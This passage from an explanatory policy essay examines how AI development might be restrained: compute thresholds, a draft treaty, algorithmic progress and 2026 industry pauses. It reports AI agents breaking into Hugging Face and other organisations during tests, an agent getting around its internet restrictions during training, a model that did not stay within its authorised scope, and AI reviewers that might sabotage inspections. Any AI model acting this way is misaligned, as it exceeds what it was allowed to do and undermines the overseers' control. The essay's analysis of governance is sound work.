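This weakens the uninvention argument as applied to AI. A group that wanted to resume training in 2046 could use a stored model from 2026 to repair its software, run experiments and explain old methods. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months, so much of the engineering skill that Kirgis and colleagues observed is probably already in files that anyone can download, or soon will be.

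The group would still need chips, and the model's training would not cover machines built after it. People might also have lost skills by relying on AI. In Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding*, an OpenAI speaker describes an internal AI reviewer that found faults the best human reviewers would have needed hours to find. Staff were upset when it broke. If engineers stop practising such work, removing the models would cause more disruption than it would have a few years earlier.

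### Restricting where people work and travel

Employers can use non-compete agreements to try to keep skilled people from taking what they know to a competitor. These agreements bar someone from working for a rival for a set time after leaving. California, where many leading AI companies are based, enforces almost none of them. Britain allows reasonable ones, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used terms of up to a year for some staff there. China allows terms of up to two years if the employer pays compensation.

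Many specific secrets can lose their value within a year. DeepSeek, for example, published a working method about four months after OpenAI announced o1. A researcher's judgement lasts longer, so a non-compete agreement only delays the rival's use of it.

Governments can also stop people from travelling. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal secrets. *The Information* reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek staff had had to hand in their passports. Both reports relied largely on unnamed sources. Such limits may keep skilled people from leaving China, but they cannot deny skill to China, where DeepSeek found most of its staff.

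Under the "deemed export" rule in American export law, sharing knowledge of a controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it and require a licence. Scher and colleagues suggest using this rule to help enforce a ban on some AI research.

### A legal ban on some research

Scher and colleagues propose banning research towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental tasks) and research that would make the ban harder to enforce. The ban would cover funding, teaching and publishing this research, as well as doing it. Specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. The boundary would be hard to draw, because a more efficient way to train a medical model might also work for a general one.

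Scher estimates that the relevant researchers number anywhere from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting all software engineers and AI chip company employees, with tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure. He lists 28 measures for checking that they comply, in four groups:

| Aim | Measures | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Find secret projects | 8 | Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, international search warrants |
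| Monitor declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, AI review of their code |
| Check the use of declared chips | 5 | Looking for new methods in training code, scanning requests to AI models for forbidden research |
| Prevent dangerous models and knowledge from spreading | 3 | Preventing the development of models that can do AI research, keeping existing ones secure |

Some of these have working precedents. An American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Every American nuclear power plant has had resident inspectors since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, but no member has ever done so.

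Reviewing training code would be useful even if a few researchers escaped notice. The researchers could test ideas on a handful of hidden chips, but they would want a large cluster to use the results. If inspectors monitored all the large clusters, they could search the training code for methods that nobody had published before the ban.

Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to about 1–10% of its earlier level, because he expects most people to obey the law and investors to withdraw. He calls the figure speculative. If 20,000 people had been doing this work, the remaining effort would equal that of 200 to 2,000 people. DeepSeek-V3's paper lists 199 authors, so even 200 people could be dangerous if a government gathered them in one place and gave them chips. Scattered individuals hiding from the police would achieve much less.

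Governments could also pay AI researchers who lost their jobs under a ban to do other work, as American programmes did with Soviet weapons scientists after the Cold War. The researchers might then be less tempted to join a secret project.

The measures could seriously harm civil liberties. Inspectors might read researchers' messages, interview them about their work or monitor their computers. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues argue that uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of tyranny, because a few people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is reasonably likely, and even if it is right, a government could still abuse its powers against researchers. Narrow legal limits and independent courts would help,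 but they would have to last as long as the ban.

Secret state programmes are probably the harder practical problem. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The treaty had no inspection system, so a better-designed agreement might have exposed the programme sooner. But AI research needs fewer people and less distinctive buildings, and Scher considers undeclared data centres the most difficult challenge for a ban. If AI systems become able to do the research themselves, a state could run a secret programme with hardly any scientists who might defect.

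## How one layer makes up for another

A state that left its research to AI systems would replace skilled people with weights and chips. Other layers can also replace one another, so ranking each layer separately can mislead. Cutting off a developer's chips achieves less if better methods let the developer manage with fewer, and a ban on training hardly affects someone who only wants to run an open model.

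### Which layer can replace which

| Missing layer | Possible replacement | How far it goes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for training | Better ideas and data | Several times less computation each year for the same ability | Some ideas pay off only in very large runs |
| Chips for training | Open weights | Completely, for anything the open model can already do | No new abilities, and running the model still takes chips |
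| Chips for training | A stronger model's answers | Probably several times less computation | Small models learn less, and copying alone stops at the stronger model's level |
| Data | Text and tasks written by models | Far, for mathematics and code | New facts, and answers no program can check |
| Skilled people | AI agents, manuals and public code | Much of the engineering | Judging which results to trust |
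| Code | Skilled people or coding agents | Nearly all of it, given time | Secret software that controls the chips |
| Weights | Chips, code, data and staff together | Completely, within months | When there are too few chips |
| Ideas | Skilled people with chips for experiments | Usually, within months or a few years | Ideas that need experiments nobody else can afford |

Developers can reduce the number of chips they need, but nothing in the table lets them do without chips altogether.

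In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho considers whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can make up the difference. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computation needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

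How much distillation saves depends on the size of the student model. DeepSeek's distilled model with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the AIME problems, while its version with 1.5 billion solved only 28.9%. The savings can also look larger than they are. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training computation. That 3% doesn't include the computation used to train the teacher.

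Copying the leaders' ideas helps less than one might expect, because the leaders can copy ideas too. MiniMax and Z.ai also still spend much more on computing for experiments than for their final training runs, according to Epoch AI.

The most detailed outside evidence on replacing staff comes from METR's 11-week investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But the 1.9 estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found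 most informative.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, something other than staff time, perhaps the supply of chips for experiments, must be holding back progress. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the model may be too new to have affected the results.

METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Kirgis and colleagues found a similar weakness in agents' judgement. Even fully automated research might have limits, because somebody or something would have to divide the work among millions of AI researchers and combine the results. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a July 2026 report on this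 problem.

### How fast better ideas save chips

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates a threefold yearly fall with a model that needs 10,000 H100s in 2022 and about 1,000 two years later. Cheaper hardware adds a further gain of roughly 1.3-fold a year, though a ban on new chips would end that.

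Ho and colleagues published the best-known estimate, threefold a year, in 2024. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker reached the same central estimate in 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on a common scale, gives a higher one. Scher's analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, gives the highest. Ho later reviewed these studies and gave his own guess.

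| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation | Range given | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Main training stage, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | 2 to 40 | Mostly the main training stage |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | Mostly the main training stage |
| Ho's guess in 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | All training |
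| Scher | 16-fold or about 60-fold | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 | Catching up with earlier models, including post-training |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead measures the price of running a model that reaches a given test score, which fell five- to tenfold a year, partly because of competition and better hardware.

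One reason for the spread is that Scher measured catch-up. For each level of ability, he found the models that had reached it with less computation than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them. Developers who are catching up can distill the leaders' models, copy their methods and be confident that the goal is possible. The leaders have none of these advantages, so catch-up should be faster than progress at the frontier.

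Scher's results for single levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16 and a weighted average of about 60. A critic suspected that a few inefficient models had inflated the result, but when Scher removed two of them, the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Still, trends fitted to only a few models can give absurd rates. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the computation, which would be a 244-million-fold improvement if it continued for a year.

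Another reason is that better data counts as algorithmic progress in these figures. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, although both are transformers. Epoch AI suggests that much of the gain came from cleaner web text, synthetic data and distillation. Someone who lost access to good data or to a strong model to distill from would therefore lose part of the gain, even if they knew every published method.

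The estimates also depend on scale. Other researchers had put the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold in small training runs, which is at most about 1.5-fold a year. They attribute most of the rest to the transformer's growing advantage in larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that, on this view, measured progress would have been much slower if budgets had stopped growing. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that researchers needed large amounts of computation to develop and test the biggest advances.

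Some evidence points the other way. Karpathy's nanochat became about six times as fast in five months without extra chips. But early versions of a program are easy to improve. Gundlach also warns in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that a similar contest misses the effects of scale and rewards tricks that suit the test.

### Sixteen chips and a long wait

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring, a cluster that cost about $500,000 in 2025. The following calculation is an illustration of what its owner could do. It assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at full speed and that training uses 40% of this:

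16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year

An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today is about 500 times out of reach. If efficiency improves by a constant factor each year, the wait is:

Years = ln 500 / ln (yearly factor)

| Yearly factor | Years until a one-year run is enough |
|---|---|
| 60 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 5.7 |
| 1.5 | 15 |
| 1.1 | 65 |

The last row, progress of 10% a year, is roughly what a strict research ban might achieve. The upper end of Scher's speculative guess is that effort would be cut to a tenth. If progress were proportional to effort, that would reduce a threefold yearly gain to one of about 12%. But progress would probably fall less than effort, because researchers often duplicate one another's work and AI agents could replace some of those who left.

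The rate of progress matters more than the exact limit on chips. Halving the limit to eight chips would add less than eight months to the wait if progress were threefold a year, but more than seven years if it were 10% a year.

The 60-fold rate is a poor guide to abilities that no model has yet, because it relies partly on distillation, which needs a teacher model that already has the ability. Anyone with the teacher's weights and enough chips could run it instead of distilling it. The fastest rates therefore apply mainly to people copying a closed model through its answers.

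The calculation also leaves out memory. Sixteen H100s have about 1,280 gigabytes, and a common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight. That limits the model to about 80 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. An owner could move some of the numbers to ordinary computer memory, but this would slow training.

The calculation also assumes that new methods save as much computation in a small run as in a large one, which was not true of the transformer.

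Efficiency also cannot improve forever. If it tripled every year for twenty years, a training run that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take about a minute on one H100. Nobody knows what the limit is, but a model must at least process the information it is supposed to learn.

### Training spread over many small sites

Five hundred such clusters working together could deliver 10²⁶ FLOP in a year without any algorithmic progress. If coordination wasted half their computation, reaching that total would take 1,000 clusters with 16,000 chips in all, about 0.04% of a stock of 40 million.

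The obstacle is communication, because in ordinary training the chips exchange corrections after every step. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo model, one exchange at two bytes per weight would take almost nine minutes over a connection of a billion bits per second. Over the 650,000 steps of the main stage, the exchanges alone would take more than ten years. With DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains by itself for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. One exchange every 500 steps would cut the total exchange time to about eight days.

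Developers have used related methods over the internet. In 2025 the American company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights that it had trained further with reinforcement learning on computers in many places. In 2026 another project reported doing the main training of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That training took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP by the six-FLOP rule, which is half the compute of Olmo's main stage and 1/200 of 10²⁶ FLOP.

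These projects worked in the open and did not need to hide their traffic or their members. In DiLoCo's basic form, every site also has to hold the whole model, so the memory limit still applies. People at 1,000 sites would find it hard to keep a secret, so a state or a large organisation is a more likely culprit than a group of hobbyists. Barnett rates advances in distributed training as difficult to reverse.

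### If the chips survived and something else vanished

Now suppose that the large data centres survived but another layer disappeared, and that a rich company or government wanted it back. No one has had to do this, so these times are rough guesses from the nearest cases:

| What disappears | Nearest evidence | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | Olmo's 56-day run, and perhaps three months for a frontier run | 3–6 months |
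| The leading companies' private code | Public training programs, which cover much of the same work | 3–12 months |
| All training software, public and private | No close case | 1–3 years |
| Everyone with frontier experience | DeepSeek, xAI and Meta, which took 18 months to two years | 1–3 years |
| Weights, private code and those people together | The same cases | 2–5 years |

The estimate for weights assumes that the staff still know the recipe. Epoch AI uses three months as a plausible length for a new training run, even for a company that already knows a rival's methods. If developers had no older models either, they would have no AI agents, no teacher models for distillation and no source of new synthetic data, so their first replacement might be worse than the model they lost.

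Private code should be fairly quick to replace. With little public information, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies also released reasoning models within months of o1, and like the academic team, they had working software to build on.

Losing the public software too would be much worse. A coding agent could help rewrite it, but nobody could run the agent until people had rewritten enough of the software to start the chips. Nvidia's engineers could probably do this because they know how its chips work, but outsiders would have to learn much of that by experiment.

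The estimate for people is the least certain. DeepSeek, xAI and Meta were all able to hire experienced staff. If no such staff were available, newcomers would still have manuals and AI agents to help with the engineering, but they would probably waste some large training runs before they learned what to scale up.

Replacing the chips would take longer than any of this. Scher and colleagues suggest that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure if governments decommissioned the existing chips and their supply chain.

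## Proposals for lasting restraint, layer by layer

Developers can often make up for one missing layer with another, so a restraint on chips alone would weaken as methods improved. The most detailed proposal for a lasting restraint, a draft treaty that Scher and three colleagues published in November 2025, covers several layers. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone.

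### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues favour a halt, possibly for decades. They argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence do what people want, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at everything. Most respondents gave a lower figure, and someone who thinks the danger is remote will find the treaty's drawbacks hard to justify. Scher and colleagues list some of these drawbacks, including lost benefits from better AI, losses for investors and the end of the American lead.

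| Rule | Layer | Failure it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Weights | A developer creates a dangerous model and can't prove that it has deleted it |
| No more than 10²³ FLOP of further training for existing models | Weights | Someone turns a published model into a much stronger one |
| Approval and monitoring of runs above 10²² FLOP | Code, data and ideas | New methods make smaller runs dangerous |
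| No more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites | Chips already built | A secret data centre trains a forbidden model |
| Tracking of new chips from the factory to a monitored site | New chips | An untracked stock builds up |
| Limits on research into better methods, better chips and scattered training | Ideas and skilled people | Small clusters become powerful enough to evade the other rules |

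The 10²⁴ limit is about the compute used in the main stage of the Olmo run and a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took. Scher and colleagues set it below the frontier to leave a margin for better methods. By their count, 50 to 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, which makes the halt less disruptive and avoids a ban on open weights that nobody could enforce.

For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the code could use only methods on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, a small private cluster, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

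Countries would have 120 days to find and declare their larger clusters. Owners could keep their chips, but some would have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Chips in different buildings would count as one cluster if they worked together, although inspectors would struggle to find such clusters.

A council would run the treaty, and its first members, the United States and China, would each have a veto. These vetoes seriously weaken the rules for surprise inspections. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's request, but the council could make that request only if all its members agreed, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled this rule on a stricter one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a three-quarters majority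 of the council votes to stop it. The draft treaty relies on each power's intelligence services to make up for blocked inspections.

If sanctions and diplomacy failed, the treaty would allow its members to sabotage, seize or bomb data centres, even in countries that had never signed. Scher and colleagues call military force a last resort and point to the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The threat might deter a small country, but the United States and China could not easily carry it out against each other without risking a war between nuclear powers.

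### Is computation the right thing to limit?

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, objected to limits of this kind in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the link between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large 2023 model that was soon outperformed by much smaller ones, including the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. By the six-FLOP rule, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training the small Llama about 7 × 10²³. The treaty would therefore have banned Falcon, though inspectors could have approved the more capable Llama.

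Hooker also pointed out that a developer can improve a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem or giving it tools, neither of which adds to the total training compute. It is often unclear what belongs in that total, such as whether a distilled model's figure should include its teacher's training. If governments insist on thresholds, Hooker recommends adjusting them as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

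Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept much of this in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) but defend thresholds as a first filter. A developer can estimate a run's computation before it starts, outsiders can check the figure, and a high threshold spares small developers any paperwork. Regulators can then look more closely at what the few largest models can do. Heim and Koessler advise against using computation alone to decide what a developer must do about a risk.

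The treaty goes further than they recommend, because it would forbid runs above a certain size. A filter that wrongly catches a harmless model only delays the developer while the model is reviewed, but a ban would prevent the model altogether. Scher and colleagues reply that they would prefer to limit abilities, but that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They would also allow exemptions, such as for medical systems and self-driving cars, and let a technical body change the limits. Their reply is convincing about large new runs but less so about small ones, because the safety of a 10²⁴ FLOP limit depends on what the best methods can do with that much computation. The treaty relies on its research ban to slow improvements in those methods.

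### Barnett's list of ways to lose control

Barnett, who is also one of the treaty's four authors, lists 15 developments that could make such a treaty unworkable and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI, or large gains from running models for longer; creating a dangerous model; releasing one; releasing an AI system that can survive and copy itself without help |
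| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; better methods for scattered training; failed research limits; society's dependence on AI; a less favourable balance between the powers |
| Reversible | Ways to cheat chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

Barnett's rating for algorithmic progress is right in that nobody can withdraw a published method, but a method's usefulness also depends on the other layers. The transformer, for example, would help people confined to 16 chips less than it helps the leading companies. Governments could also respond to better methods by lowering the limits on computation. Barnett expects those limits to fail completely only later, for example when a single gaming card is enough to train a dangerous model.

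Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes any model that could substantially help to develop a more harmful one. Anthropic's models already speed up the company's research, according to METR's autumn investigation. If that counts as substantial help, the world may already have passed a point that Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse. There is still time if substantial help means doing research without people. Barnett admits that nobody knows how to measure where this point lies.

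Keeping a released model off unmonitored clusters would be hard, even if it were as large as Kimi K3, whose published files are slightly too big for the chip memory the treaty would allow such a cluster. People could compress the model, or keep part of it in ordinary memory and accept slow answers, so the memory limit would inconvenience them but be unlikely to stop them.

The chip ratings also seem about right. Untracked chips eventually fail, so a government that lost track of some could wait for the problem to shrink, probably over decades. But a country that has learned to make its own advanced chips could keep replacing them. If China reached that point and refused inspections, reversing a loss of track of new production would be closer to "almost impossible" than "difficult".

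Barnett wants governments to act early because nobody can see the points of no return in advance. His immediate proposals are modest. They include tracking chips, making developers report what their models can do, and sharing information with China. None of them would stop a training run, and a government that later decided against a halt would have lost little. This weakens the possible objection that his reasoning would justify restrictions at any time, whatever the evidence.

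### Controlling access and building defences

Many people who take the dangers seriously would rather restrict who can use powerful models and make society harder to attack. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this kind of resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think limits on the spread of AI are hard to enforce and leave society dependent on a barrier that may fail all at once.

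Defences can keep working after a leak. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials as well as advice, so companies that make DNA to order can check their customers and refuse dangerous sequences. Companies can find and repair faults in their software before attackers exploit them, and AI developers can help by giving defenders their strongest tools first. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. These measures would let people keep benefiting from better AI, and many would be worth paying for even if AI stopped improving.

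Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may always take fewer resources than defending against them. Even where defenders would eventually win, they may need years to repair old systems, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired system. Access controls also assume that the danger comes from the user. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cyber abilities. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack, although no customer had asked them to.

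This disagreement depends largely on how capable AI becomes. Better defences are a good response to criminals with somewhat better tools, but a much weaker one to a system that could out-plan all the defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system will exist soon, if ever.

### Liability and reporting

Governments could also let development continue but make companies pay for the harm they cause. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a version of this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A developer knows more about its model than any regulator, so if it expects to pay for accidents, it has a reason to look for dangers that no rule covers. The government wouldn't have to estimate how many FLOP are safe or wait for China to agree.

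Liability has a limit, because no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Weil proposes letting courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, and requiring developers to buy insurance. Insurers would then have their own reasons to check a model before release. But courts would have to judge how close an accident came to disaster, and insurers have no history on which to base their prices.

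Reporting laws give the public and regulators some of the information they would need. California passed one in September 2025 that applies mainly to large companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. These companies must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute thresholds in a similar way.

These laws act on companies' decisions and leave all six layers available. They can make a careful company more careful, but they do little to constrain a foreign government or someone running open weights in private. Barnett acknowledges that governments content with this lower level of assurance need his monitoring less.

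### Openness as protection against concentrated power

Supporters of open development fear a halt partly because of who would enforce it. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict control of AI development would hand the technology to a few companies and governments, which could use it to dominate everyone else. He would regulate harmful uses but let people build and study models freely, so that many of them could notice dangers and work on defences.

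The draft treaty gives this argument some support, because its council could amend the treaty for every member state as soon as the United States and China agreed. A halt might also preserve the leading companies' advantage. They could keep selling their best closed models from before the halt, but no open developer could legally train a model as good. Open models now trail by a few months, and under the treaty that gap could last for decades unless a company chose to publish its weights.

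Scher and colleagues answer fears of tyranny by arguing that without a halt, a few people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That answer also applies here. Open weights alone would not prevent such control while five companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Openness protects better against companies that overcharge or withdraw a service than against a company that is far ahead and keeps its best model private.

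### What companies and governments held back in 2026

Several companies restrained themselves during 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong:

| Restraint | Layer it touched | How long it held |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause in some training | New weights | Two weeks, or until 28 August for the largest planned run |
| Anthropic's pause in riskier training and outside cyber tests | Practice tasks, a form of data | Several weeks for the training |
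| OpenAI's September pause for its most capable models | New weights, and the use of existing ones | No fixed end when announced |
| The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Access to weights | Past the planned October date |
| The White House accord | None directly | As long as the companies choose to follow it |
| US–China talks | None directly | Still under way in late November |

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models it was preparing for release. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had discovered that its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. It described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

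On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It promised not to resume training until it was confident in additional safeguards, as the Associated Press reported that month in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that GPT-6.1 Astra would not come out in October as planned. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

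These decisions are evidence against the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop. But they were all decisions not to use something the company still had. OpenAI kept its chips, staff and weights, so it could restart its largest run whenever it chose. Its competitors did not wait for it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

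Promises to stop in future have also proved fragile. From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 the company dropped this commitment for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. An auditor could make later rules easier to enforce. But the accord doesn't limit what anyone may train, and no court can enforce it.

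The United States and China agreed that month to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general, and the Chinese statement uses the term "AI". The talks are therefore not specifically about the systems that Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

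Before Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that in September Trump had been reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Bessent said the leaders agreed at the meeting that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

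Trump also spoke in Shenzhen against global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The summit produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and it came days after Washington tightened its chip controls again. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

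Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage path to their treaty, starting with joint declarations and better communication. The incident channel and the statement on military AI belong to the first two stages. Limits on training come in the third stage, and neither government has proposed them.

### Keeping a restraint going for decades

The treaty's limits would need constant revision. To keep the most capable permitted model at the same level, governments would have to lower the training limit as fast as methods improved:

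Limit after t years = 10²⁴ / (yearly factor)^t

The same applies to the number of chips that people may keep without monitoring:

| Yearly fall in computation needed | 10²⁴ limit reaches 10²² after | 16-chip limit reaches one chip after |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4 years | 2.5 years |
| 1.5-fold | 11 years | 7 years |
| 1.1-fold | 48 years | 29 years |

If the limit fell below one chip, inspectors would have to monitor powerful home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable. A treaty meant to last thirty years therefore needs a research ban that holds progress to about 10% a year, far below any recent estimate of the actual rate. The technical body's head could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Each lower limit would outlaw something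 that had been legal, so either country might refuse at any revision.

The inspectors would check a register of large clusters, which each country would update every 90 days, track new chips from the factory and monitor how declared chips were used. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, shows that work on this scale can continue for decades. It monitors more than 700 facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

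AI inspectors would also need to recognise forbidden methods. This requires people who understand frontier training, but the treaty would stop most of them from practising it. After twenty years, inspectors might know the methods of the 2020s only from manuals, as young weapons designers know nuclear tests. The treaty's technical body would preserve some of this skill by testing permitted models. Scher suggests that AI systems could review code for forbidden research, but he warns that people might trick these systems or that the systems might sabotage the reviews. The inspectors would still need experts to check the systems' work.

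Agreement among the powers may be the hardest part to maintain. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles had no end date, but the United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted since 1970, yet North Korea withdrew and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Under the proposed AI treaty, a departing country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, but a country leaving to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to keep them.

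By Scher and colleagues' figures, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in less than three hours and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days. They suggest switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's chips, or locks that stop a chip from working unless several countries keep renewing its licence. Current chips have neither, and they think secure versions could take two to five years to develop.

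The danger of a quick restart would not fade, because the treaty would let factories continue replacing worn-out chips so that people could keep using existing AI. Chipmakers would keep their skills, and data centres would stay full of working chips. Closing the factories and scrapping the chips would give other countries far more warning of a restart, but it would deprive everyone of the AI they already use. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version because they thought governments were more likely to accept it, so restraint under their treaty would depend on inspection for as long as it lasted.
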